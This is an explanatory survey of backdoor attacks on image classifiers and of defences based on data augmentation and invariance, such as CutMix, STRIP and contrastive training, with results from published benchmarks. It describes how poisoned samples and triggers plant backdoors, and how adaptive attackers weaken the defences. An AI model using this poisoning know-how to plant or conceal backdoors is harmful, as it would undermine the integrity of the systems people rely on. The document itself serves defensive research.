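# How well backdoor defences based on data augmentation and invariance hold up

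## What is a backdoor, and where does data augmentation enter the defence?

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on held-out test images, doesn't reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. One of its networks recognised ordinary street signs correctly but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. Most later work on attacks and defences has also used images.

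Engineers routinely use data augmentation when training such classifiers: they crop, flip, rotate or blend the training images to get more varied examples from the same data. Augmentation matters for backdoors because it can affect an object and a trigger differently. A flip leaves a truck looking like a truck but moves a sticker from one corner to the other. Blending in a second picture may make the truck unrecognisable but leave the sticker clearly visible. Several defences try to exploit such differences.

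### A patch on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as truck, frog and bird. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for a common network (PreAct-ResNet18) trained on the unpoisoned data.

Suppose an attacker takes 75 training images that do not show birds, puts a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". The pattern covers nine of 1,024 pixels. Nothing else in these images supports the label "bird", so a network that fits them learns to rely on the pattern. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this attack and found that 75 images were enough to plant a working backdoor.

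The corner pattern is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the 75 altered training images are the poisoned samples. A test image that carries the pattern is a triggered input. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 75/50,000, or 0.15%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses a separate ratio for each class. The training set holds 5,000 real bird images and 75 poisoned ones, so about 1.5% of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned. That is about ten times the overall rate, and is more relevant to a defender who examines one class at a time.

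Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and an attacker wants it to stay where it was. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. With *p*(*x*) for the image *x* with the patch added,

ASR = Pr[ *f*(*p*(*x*)) = bird | the true class of *x* is not bird ].

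The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. To measure the ASR, one sets aside the 1,000 bird images and patches the other 9,000. If the network labels 8,730 of them "bird", the ASR is 8,730/9,000 = 97%.

Leaving the birds out of the ASR changes the score of a successful defence. If a network ignores the patch entirely, recognises 940 of the 1,000 birds and mistakes 60 other images for birds, its ASR is 60/9,000, or 0.7%. Counting the birds as well would raise it to 1,000/10,000, or 10%, although no backdoor is at work. Turner and colleagues exclude the target class, as do Guo and colleagues. The formula in a recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not exclude it, so low ASRs from different papers should be compared with care.

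Some defences, known as input-level detection, leave the network unchanged and check each incoming image for a trigger. The detector gives every input a suspicion score, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. AUROC measures the quality of the ranking independently of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn triggered input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. For example, if two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones, which can happen when an attack reverses the regularity the detector relies on.

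### Kinds of trigger, kinds of attacker

The corner patch is the simplest trigger in a large family.

- A **patch** trigger overwrites a small region of the image.
- A **blended** trigger mixes a second picture *t* faintly into the image, giving (1 − λ)*x* + λ*t* with a small weight λ. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, reached an ASR above 90% on face recognition with about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of some 600,000.
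- A **warped** trigger adds no content and instead bends the whole picture slightly and smoothly. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, measured an ASR of 99.55% with a clean accuracy of 94.15%.
- A **sample-specific** trigger differs from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used a neural encoder to hide a short string in each picture as faint noise, and the noise depends on the picture.
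- A **clean-label** attack is defined by its labels, whatever the trigger looks like: the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label remains true.

Clean-label attacks are harder than the running example suggests. Turner and colleagues found that adding a patch to images of real birds has little effect, because the network can recognise the bird without it. Their attack therefore also makes the birds in the poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the patch is the easier cue.

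A static trigger has the same appearance and position in every input. The corner patch in the running example is static, and so is a blended picture that covers every image in the same way. Many defences were designed with static triggers in mind, and the patch is an especially easy test. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, most defences removed the patch backdoor easily, but most failed to remove the blended-trigger backdoor on all four datasets, although that trigger is nearly as old.

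Attackers also differ in what they control. A data-poisoning attacker can only add altered examples to the training set, for instance by posting images online for someone else to collect. Li and colleagues assume such an attacker for their sample-specific trigger, one who knows neither the network's architecture nor the training procedure. An attacker who controls training has far more power, and can choose the loss function, the training schedule and every example. Gu and colleagues consider this case, in which a user outsources training or downloads a finished network and checks only its accuracy. Nguyen and Tran used this control to train the network on images with other, random warps, correctly labelled, so that it would respond to one particular warp and not to warping in general.

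The available defences depend on who trains the network. A defender who trains it can inspect the data and change the training procedure. A defender who receives a finished network from a dishonest trainer can do neither, as Guo and colleagues point out, and has to work with the network and the inputs that reach it.

### What it means for a network to be invariant

An image classifier falls naturally into two parts. The larger part turns the image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and a small final part turns those numbers into a label:

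*f*(*x*) = classifier(features(*x*)).

The latent representation is usually the activations of the last hidden layer, which are 512 numbers in a ResNet-18. The final part of the model computes little more than a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the model predicts the class with the largest sum.

Let *T* be an augmentation, such as a horizontal flip. The network has prediction invariance on *x* if its predicted label stays the same after the augmentation, *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). It has feature invariance if its latent representation barely changes, features(*T*(*x*)) ≈ features(*x*). *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves that exactly invariant features imply an invariant output, but that an invariant output does not imply invariant features.

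A toy network with two features shows why. It outputs "truck" when the first feature is larger and "bird" when the second is. If flipping an image changes its features from (5, 1) to (2, 1), the representation changes a lot but the label is still "truck". If flipping another image changes its features from (3.0, 2.9) to (2.9, 3.0), the representation barely changes but the label becomes "bird". Invariant features therefore guarantee the same label only if the invariance is exact, since even a small change can switch the label near a boundary between classes.

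To say how near is near, one needs a scale. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, compare the distance between an image and its augmented copy with the average distance between that image and the others in the dataset:

invariance score = 1 − *d*(*x*, *T*(*x*)) / average of *d*(*x*, *x*′) over the images *x*′ in the dataset,

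where *d* is the mean squared difference between the activations at a given layer. A score of 1 means that the copy has the same representation as the original. A score of 0 means that the network places the flipped truck as far from the original truck as it places a typical other picture. A network can score poorly here and still predict the right label for both copies, so good accuracy on augmented images is no evidence of feature invariance. Whether training on augmented images produces feature invariance is a matter for measurement, and the published measurements do not all agree.

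### Four places to act

A defender can use data augmentation and invariance during training, just before a prediction, when comparing predictions, or when examining latent representations. Each use rests on an assumption about how triggers behave, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence needs one.

A defender who controls training can train on augmented data, hoping that the backdoor never forms. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) study this defence in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They use strong augmentations such as mixup, which averages two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. In the running example, CutMix sometimes pastes a piece of frog over the corner of a patched truck. The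 network then receives an example labelled partly "bird" with no patch in it, so the patch becomes a less reliable cue. Mixup keeps the whole patch but makes it fainter. The assumption is that augmentation weakens the link between trigger and target class more than it weakens the link between real objects and their labels.

**Predicting on *T*(*x*) instead of *x*.** If the network may already contain a backdoor, the defender can transform every input and use only the prediction for the transformed image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, propose flipping the image or slightly shrinking it. A flip moves the patch to the opposite corner, where it never appeared during training. The method needs no clean data and no access to the network's weights, so even a customer who rents the classifier over the internet can use it. It assumes that the transformation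 stops the trigger from activating the backdoor but leaves the object recognisable.

**Comparing *x* with *T*(*x*).** The defender can also run the network on both versions and use the difference between the results as evidence of a trigger. The best-known example, STRIP, superimposes a series of other pictures on the input and records how much the predicted label varies. The blending is heavy enough that a clean truck's label changes from one overlay to the next, whereas a patched truck tends to remain a "bird" throughout. An unusually steady prediction is therefore a warning sign. Other detectors use milder changes or look for instability instead. All these methods rely on the assumption that triggered inputs respond to the augmentation measurably differently from clean ones.

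The direction of that difference depends on the augmentation. Predicting on a flipped image helps only if the flip breaks the trigger, and STRIP works only if the trigger withstands the overlay. The same corner patch can meet both conditions, since a flip moves it and an overlay leaves it in place. But a detector tuned to one direction can fail badly on a trigger that behaves the other way. In their paper on sample-specific triggers, Li and colleagues add that STRIP assumes that the trigger works regardless of the image around it. Every comparison also requires extra passes through the network, and some clean inputs will look suspicious by chance. Wu and colleagues list a method called FCT that makes the comparison earlier, on the training set, to pick out samples whose activations are unusually sensitive to transformation.

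A defender can also **search the latent space for a cluster** of poisoned images, which needs no augmentation. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, computes the latent representation of every image labelled "bird", and looks for a group that stands apart. The network can recognise the 5,000 real birds by their wings and beaks but the 75 false ones only by the patch, so it may well represent the two groups differently. If it does, the defender can delete the smaller group and train again. The method relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples of the target class form distinct groups in latent space.

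## Do networks become invariant to the augmentations they are trained on?

Networks become only partly invariant to the augmentations they are trained on. After training on augmented images, a network usually gives an image and its altered copy the same label if the image resembles the training data. On less familiar images, the label changes much more often. The latent representation is even less reliably invariant. It stays fairly stable in some trained networks, but in at least one it changed about as much as the raw pixels did. Any defence that compares an input with altered copies therefore has to distinguish the effect of a trigger from the changes that augmentation causes in the network's response to clean inputs.

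### What augmented training guarantees

Augmented training minimises the loss over every training image and all its altered copies, with the label unchanged:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ average over *T* of loss( *f*(*T*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ ).

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, point out that this objective is symmetric but the function that minimises it need not be. They prove that the minimiser is invariant in the special case where the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex, and the augmentations form a group of linear operations on the image. The four quarter-turn rotations are such a group because combining any two gives one of the four, and each has an inverse.

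A two-pixel image shows why this works. Suppose a flip turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₂, *x*₁), and the model computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The training set contains every image and its mirror image under the same label, so swapping the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ leaves the total loss unchanged. If the images are varied enough, a strictly convex loss has a single minimum, so the weights there must stay the same when swapped, which means *w*₁ = *w*₂. The model therefore gives the same score to (3, 1) and (1, 3), and to every other mirrored pair, including images unlike anything in the training set.

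Deep networks are not linear, and their loss is not convex in the weights. They have many good solutions, and swapping still turns one into another, but the two need not be the same. For instance, a network could fit a truck and its mirror image with separate sets of hidden units. An unfamiliar picture might then activate one set while its mirror image fails to activate the other, even though the training loss would be as low as a symmetric network's.

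A more direct way to get invariant predictions is to average the network's outputs over the augmentations. For flips the invariance is exact, because an image and its mirror image produce the same pair of inputs to average. For a limited range of rotations it is only approximate, because averaging over turns of up to 15 degrees either way covers −15 to 15 degrees for an upright image but −5 to 25 degrees for one already rotated by 10. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging at inference, even after training with augmentation. Averaging requires extra passes through the network and does not change its representations of the individual copies.

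Full invariance isn't always desirable, since a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 if it is rotated far enough. In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) let a network learn the range of augmentations along with its weights. On randomly rotated digits, it learned to use all rotations. On video-game characters whose label depended on whether they were upright or upside down, it learned a range of up to about 45 degrees. When the label was a face's angle of rotation, it learned no invariance. A clean network whose output changes under an augmentation may therefore be working correctly.

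### Predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images

Lyle and colleagues tested how well learned invariance carries over to new data. They trained fully connected networks on either MNIST (small black-and-white images of handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (images of clothing in the same format), and augmented the training data with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. They then rotated test images and measured how much the outputs varied.

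Each network's outputs became stable across rotations of test images from its own dataset. But as the digit network's outputs varied less across rotations of digits, they varied more across rotations of clothes. The amount of variation on the unfamiliar dataset also differed considerably between random seeds. The digit network had evidently learned to handle rotated digits in a way that did not help with rotated clothes.

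Much smaller changes can also change a prediction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one test they cut a random square out of the photograph, as in the networks' training, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. People can't see the difference between the two versions in either test. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that supply pretrained networks.

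| Network | Crop moved by one pixel | Small picture on black moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

To check whether these were near-ties, in which a tiny change tips the balance between two classes, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. On average it moved by 3 to 6 percentage points in the crop test and by 3 to 9 in the other, so some individual jumps must have been large.

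The black background is unlike the images the networks were trained on, which partly explains the higher rates in the last column. The rate also depended on the size of the embedded picture. At about 220 pixels across, close to the size two of the networks are built for, the label changed about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate approached 30% for the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss then returned to ordinary crops and sorted the photographs by how closely they resembled their ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical photographs, such as a dog's face filling the middle of the frame, the label almost never changed. For the least typical, the rate approached 30%, even though the training included random crops.

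The architecture of most convolutional networks does not guarantee invariance to shifts. They apply the same filters everywhere in the image, but they also discard positions between layers, for example by keeping only every second one. A detector that responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre will fire if the wheel lands on a position the network keeps, but not if it lands one pixel to the side. In one network the combined reduction was a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. Blurring before each reduction helps, but a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted label in about 15% of cases in the harder tests. A small network that discarded no positions was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10, but keeping every position takes a lot of computation for large images.

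A network's predictions can also stay steady under an augmentation because the network responds little to any change in its input. Kvinge and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained on rotated digits with identical networks whose weights were still random. They rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and measured how far each output distribution strayed from the average over all eight rotations. The images included noisy and blurred digits, characters from other alphabets and greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. By this measure, the untrained networks made the most invariant predictions, because they give nearly the same output for every image.

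The trained and untrained networks did differ in their latent representations. This measure divides the spread among the eight rotated copies by the typical distance between different images, so a network doesn't score as invariant just because it maps everything to nearly the same point. By this measure, the untrained networks were much *less* invariant than the trained ones. The trained networks kept some of their invariance on the unfamiliar datasets, a less pessimistic result than that of Lyle and colleagues. The two experiments use different architectures and sets of rotations, and one measures outputs while the other measures features, so they don't directly contradict each other.

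### How the features can move while the label stays put

Suppose a network has three features. The first is the truck score, the second is the bird score, and the third encodes which way the object faces and has no weight in the final part of the network. Flipping a picture of a truck changes its features from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 6). The scores stay at 4 and 1, so the network predicts "truck" with the same probability, about 95%.

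The mean squared difference between the two vectors is 36/3 = 12. The dataset also contains three other pictures, a truck at (4, 1, 3) and two birds at (1, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 0). Their mean squared differences from the original truck are 3, 9 and 6, which average 6. The invariance score defined in the previous section is therefore 1 − 12/6 = −1. In feature space, the flipped truck is further from the original than either bird is. Cosine similarity, a common alternative, compares only the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they agree. Here it is 0.57.

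Real networks have far more room for this. A ResNet-18 computes its ten CIFAR-10 class scores as weighted sums of 512 features, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without altering any score. Training on labels alone does not directly constrain movement in those directions.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows the same thing with real images. The experiment adds coordinates to a network's representation without changing the predictor, so no test based on labels or probabilities could detect the difference. On STL-10, another set of object photographs, the added coordinates raised the measured sensitivity to colour changes by 0.230 and to cropping and resizing by 0.231.

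### Measuring the features of trained classifiers

Hernández-García and colleagues applied their invariance score to a network with nine convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training set). The augmentations were geometric changes, such as shifts and rotations, and changes in brightness and contrast. They compared each of the 10,000 test images with five altered copies, using milder changes than the training had allowed. The network's representations were no more invariant than the pixels at any layer, even though it had seen such copies throughout training.

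They attributed this to the way augmentation normally works. The network meets one version of a truck in one epoch and another version in the next, with nothing to indicate that the two belong together. Their remedy was to put several copies of each image into the same training batch and add a second term to the loss:

total loss = (1 − α) · classification loss + Σ over layers α*ₗ* · (average distance between copies of one image / average distance between all images in the batch).

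The weights α*ₗ* added up to α = 0.1, and the last layer's weight was ten times the first layer's. With this term, invariance increased with each layer except the final one, which produces the class scores. Without it, the ratio that the term penalises kept growing during training. Test accuracy was 92.2% with the term and 91.5% without it, and adding the term made training take about 10% longer.

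Ordinary augmentation looks more effective in other measurements. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) divided each activation's variance across augmented copies of an image by its variance across different images. A value of 0 means that the activation doesn't change under augmentation, and a value of 1 means that it varies as much across augmented copies as across different images. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly wide ranges of rotation, scaling or translation. Training with wider ranges made activations more invariant, mostly in the fully connected layers near the end and occasionally in the last convolutional layers.

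This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it may seem to. The network of Hernández-García and colleagues had no fully connected layers, where Quiroga and colleagues found most of the gain. The baselines also differ, because one study compared features with pixels and the other compared networks trained with more and less augmentation. Augmentation can make a network more invariant without making it invariant enough for a detector.

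Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights. The average invariance of each layer was almost the same in all 30 and settled within the first epoch or two, but it varied with the dataset and the type of augmentation.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, with and without small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. They scored the network's features from 0 to 1 on two properties. Features are invariant if they stay the same when the image is transformed, and *equivariant* if they change in a regular way, so that a fixed linear operation could recover the old features from the new. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

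So augmentation helps, but 0.41 is still far from 1. Equivariance also rises, which shows that the network learns in part to represent the altered image in an orderly way, with its position and angle still recorded in the features. That is useful for classification, but it means a detector that measures distances in feature space has to allow for more movement. However, the scores describe spatial patterns in the layer's feature maps, so they don't translate directly into distances between the final 512-number vectors.

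### Vision transformers and self-supervised encoders

Most of the results so far concern convolutional networks trained on labelled images. Many current systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and many start from an encoder trained on huge numbers of images without class labels. Neither change has made networks automatically invariant to the augmentations they are trained on.

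Transformers can learn to be invariant to the augmentations they are trained on. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) examines small transformers trained with rotations on ModelNet10, a set of three-dimensional household objects. The attention maps, which record how strongly the parts of an input influence one another, became strongly invariant to rotation in both blocks of the network, and training with more augmentations increased this invariance.

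Whether transformers learn more invariance than convolutional networks depends on what one measures. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) covers hundreds of pretrained models and finds that transformers often respond more consistently to shifts than convolutional networks do. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports the opposite for intermediate features, under both shifts and rotations. Both can be right, since a network's output may be consistent even when its intermediate features are not.

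Building shift invariance into the architecture works better than relying on training to produce it. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer without the loss of position information that causes the one-pixel failures. It is about 99% consistent when images are shifted by a fraction of a pixel and wrap around at the edges. It is also more robust than similar models to realistic shifts, though the gain is smaller than the 99% figure might suggest, and the model needs more computation.

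Self-supervised training is the more promising development for features, because some of its objectives ask for invariance outright. SimCLR, for example, uses contrastive training: it pulls the representations of two augmented copies of an image together and pushes those of different images apart. Kvinge and colleagues compared four networks from the ResNet family on mirror images of ImageNet photographs, two of them trained on labels and two without. SimCLR's features were clearly the most invariant. (If the data contain poisoned samples, the same pull also acts on copies that carry the trigger.)

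The other self-supervised network in that comparison, trained with DINO, beat the networks trained on labels under some distance measures but not others. DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, train a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on differently augmented views. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes this as enforcing representations that are invariant to augmentation. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, uses very little augmentation. Captions may mention orientation or viewpoint, so CLIP's objective rewards keeping that information.

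Large encoders are far from generally invariant. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models under nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, noise and several blurs. For each image, they made versions of varying strength and found the smallest ball in feature space that contained all of them. They judged the encoders "generally non-robust", though CLIP transformers were consistently more robust than CLIP ResNets of similar size. Blurring like that from frosted glass also lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on one of these encoders by 9.4%.

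The radius of the ball doesn't account for the distance between different images, so it can't show whether an altered truck ends up nearer to a bird. It also reflects the most extreme versions of an image. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a change in brightness will barely affect a large modern encoder. Liu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by fine-tuning the encoder with an extra loss term for invariance, much as Hernández-García and colleagues had done in 2019.

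Results for rotation are similar. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features of rotated image pairs in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text. Cosine similarity fell as the angle grew in all four, most steeply in DINOv2. An encoder trained for invariance can still be sensitive to changes its training left out. DINOv2's training pushes hard for invariance, but it uses views that differ in crop, colour and blur, not rotation.

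### The false-alarm floor

Augmentation can change a network's predictions on clean inputs too, so a detector that looks for such changes will flag some of these inputs. If a detector raises an alarm whenever a one-pixel shift of the crop changes the predicted label, the crop column of the table shows its false-alarm rate, which is between 5% and 14% depending on the network.

Suppose 10 triggered inputs arrive along with those 10,000 clean ones, and the detector catches all 10. Even at the lower rate, only 10 of the 510 alarms are genuine, or about 2%. At the higher rate, 10 of the 1,410 alarms are genuine, or 0.7%. Yet the AUROC at the higher rate, counting ties as half, is 0.86 + 0.14/2 = 0.93, which most readers would consider good.

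If a detector uses a continuous score, such as the distance the features move, the operator can choose the false-alarm rate, but the scores of clean and triggered inputs still overlap. If 20% of clean inputs move further than the median triggered input, any threshold low enough to catch half the triggered inputs also flags at least 20% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggered inputs. This is why the FCT detector mentioned earlier works well only if clean features move little.

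Repeating the test with more augmentations gives limited help, because the same inputs tend to be unstable each time. Suppose 80% of clean images are typical and never change label, while the other 20% change it on 30% of shifts. The overall rate for a single shift is then 6%, in line with the table. If the detector tries ten independent shifts and raises an alarm at any change, it flags 97% of the atypical images, which is 19% of all clean inputs. Requiring several changes before an alarm would lower the total, but the remaining false alarms would still fall on atypical images, so a system that rejects flagged inputs would serve users with such images worst.

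The floor also rises when the inputs change. If an operator sets the threshold on well-framed test photographs, the rate may be near 10% on those photographs but close to 30% once the system is deployed on images with smaller objects, as it was in the tests with embedded pictures.

Invariance causes false alarms in a detector like STRIP, which treats an input as suspicious if the network's prediction stays steady under augmentation. The more invariant the network is to that augmentation, the more clean inputs the detector flags. A one-pixel shift would be useless as a probe because it almost never changes the label of a typical clean photograph. The augmentation has to be severe enough to change predictions on clean inputs, which is why STRIP blends whole pictures into the input.

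In either case the operator has to measure the floor by running clean inputs through the specific network. The results of Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the measurement may still hold after the same architecture is retrained on the same data, at least for small convolutional networks. The operator has to measure the floor again for a new dataset or a different augmentation.

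## Does training with strong augmentation keep a backdoor out?

Strong augmentation weakens some backdoors but does not reliably keep them out. In the best-known test, CutMix reduced the attack success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 36%, while mixup left it at 100%. An augmentation helps when it breaks the connection between the trigger and the label, which is much harder when the trigger covers the whole image. Training that directly rewards invariance may even help the attacker.

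### Mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp

Ordinary augmentation alters one image at a time and keeps its label. Mixup averages two training images *x*₁ and *x*₂ and their labels *y*₁ and *y*₂, with a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

*x̃* = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂ and *ỹ* = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂.

With λ = 0.7, a truck and a frog become a double exposure labelled 70% "truck" and 30% "frog". CutMix mixes the labels in the same way, but it pastes a box from the second image onto the first:

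*x̃* = *M* ⊙ *x*₁ + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*₂ and *ỹ* = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂.

Here *M* is a grid the size of the image, with zeros inside a randomly placed box and ones elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The sides of the box are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so the box has 1 − λ of the image's area. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.75, the box is 16 pixels on a side. It fills a quarter of the image, and the second image contributes a quarter of the label.

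Cutout blanks out a box and leaves the label alone. MaxUp is a way of using other augmentations. It makes several augmented copies *x̃*ᵢⱼ of each image *x*ᵢ and trains on whichever copy the network currently handles worst:

minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *j* of loss( *f*(*x̃*ᵢⱼ), *y*ᵢ ).

### Why cutting should work better than blending

Suppose every bird image in the training set carries the corner patch. When mixup blends 30% of a bird image with 70% of a truck image, the patch appears at 30% strength and the label is 30% "bird". These two percentages match for any value of λ, so a network can predict the "bird" part of the label from the patch's strength alone.

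CutMix breaks this correspondence. The box may cover 10% or 60% of a bird picture without touching the corner, so the same intact patch can appear with a label of 90% "bird" or 40% "bird". Sometimes the box covers the patch, but the label is still partly "bird". The network therefore fits the labels better if it also recognises the visible parts of the bird.

The position of the patch should matter too. If all values of λ are equally likely and the box can be centred anywhere in the image, the box covers the middle pixel half the time. It covers a corner pixel only if its centre falls within half a box length of that corner in both directions. The chance of that is (1 − λ)/4, which averages one in eight.

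By the same reasoning, CutMix should do little against a trigger that covers the whole image. If the pasted box covers 40% of a bird picture with a blended trigger, it hides 40% of the trigger and reduces the weight of the "bird" label by 40%, so the trigger and the label again shrink by the same proportion.

### A patch on one class of CIFAR-10

Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4×4 patch to training images of a randomly chosen target class. They left the labels unchanged, which makes this a clean-label attack. In one version they patched all 5,000 images of the target class, which is 10% of the training set, and in the other they patched 500, or 1%. They then patched test images from one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. Each figure is an average over four runs.

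| Measure | No mixing | With mixup | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, whole class patched | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| ASR, a tenth patched | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| Clean accuracy, whole class patched | 85% | 85% | 94% |
| Clean accuracy, a tenth patched | 94% | 95% | 95% |

Mixup had no effect when the whole class carried the patch, as expected from the argument above. It helped a little when only a tenth of the class carried the patch and the network had to learn the class's real features anyway.

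Borgnia and colleagues emphasise that CutMix also raised clean accuracy by nine points, probably because it restored the network's ability to recognise the target class. A network that has only seen that class with a patch may fail to recognise it on clean test images. Losing one class out of ten would lower accuracy from 94% to about 85%, which is the baseline figure. When the attack left most of the class untouched, CutMix raised accuracy by only one point.

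An attacker who can try several images can still use a backdoor with an ASR of 23% or 36%. The test also covered only one kind of trigger and one kind of poisoning. CutMix may help less in the running example because the poisoned samples contain no birds, so the network can't use bird features to fit them.

### Attackers who know about the augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only for targeted poisoning, which is not a backdoor attack because it uses no trigger. The attacker slightly changes some training images so that the network misclassifies one particular unaltered test image. The attack they used, Witches' Brew, changes 1% of the training images. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepares these changes on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

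| Training | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

DP-SGD is a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise to the updates. It was the strongest defence against the ordinary attack, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten points.

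Most of the defences worked less well once the attacker prepared for them. Mixing four images looked almost perfect against the ordinary attack but failed more than half the time against the adaptive one. MaxUp held up best but lowered accuracy by six points, so the phrase "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the paper's title does not apply to its strongest defence. Each success rate comes from about 20 runs with one test image each, so a difference of 15 points is only three images, and CutMix's apparent improvement under the adaptive attack could easily be chance.

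Mixup did better than CutMix against the ordinary version of this attack, whereas CutMix did better against the patch. An augmentation's record against one kind of poisoning is therefore a poor guide to its performance against another. (A follow-up method, DP-InstaHide, adds random noise to mixed images to obtain a mathematical guarantee.)

### Rewarding invariance directly

Mixup and CutMix affect the features only indirectly, through the labels. Contrastive training, the method behind SimCLR, acts on the features directly. If one augmented copy of an image shows the patch and the other does not, pulling their features together should teach the network to ignore the patch.

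Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, ran this experiment as a baseline for their own defences. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a SimCLR encoder on the images without labels, and then trained a classifier on the encoder's features with the poisoned labels. The attack success rate (ASR) was only 2.6% for a patch trigger, but it was above 99.9% for two blended triggers and 99.0% for a sinusoidal trigger, which lays faint regular stripes over the whole image.

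Random cropping explains much of the difference. A crop often removes a corner patch, so SimCLR is trained to give similar representations to a truck with the patch and the same truck without it. The classifier then receives roughly ordinary truck features, and most training images with those features are labelled "truck". By contrast, a blended picture or a set of stripes is visible in every crop. The contrastive loss rewards features that two copies of an image share and most other images lack, so training encourages the encoder to represent the overlay. The defence relies on augmentation removing the trigger from some of the copies, which does not happen with these triggers.

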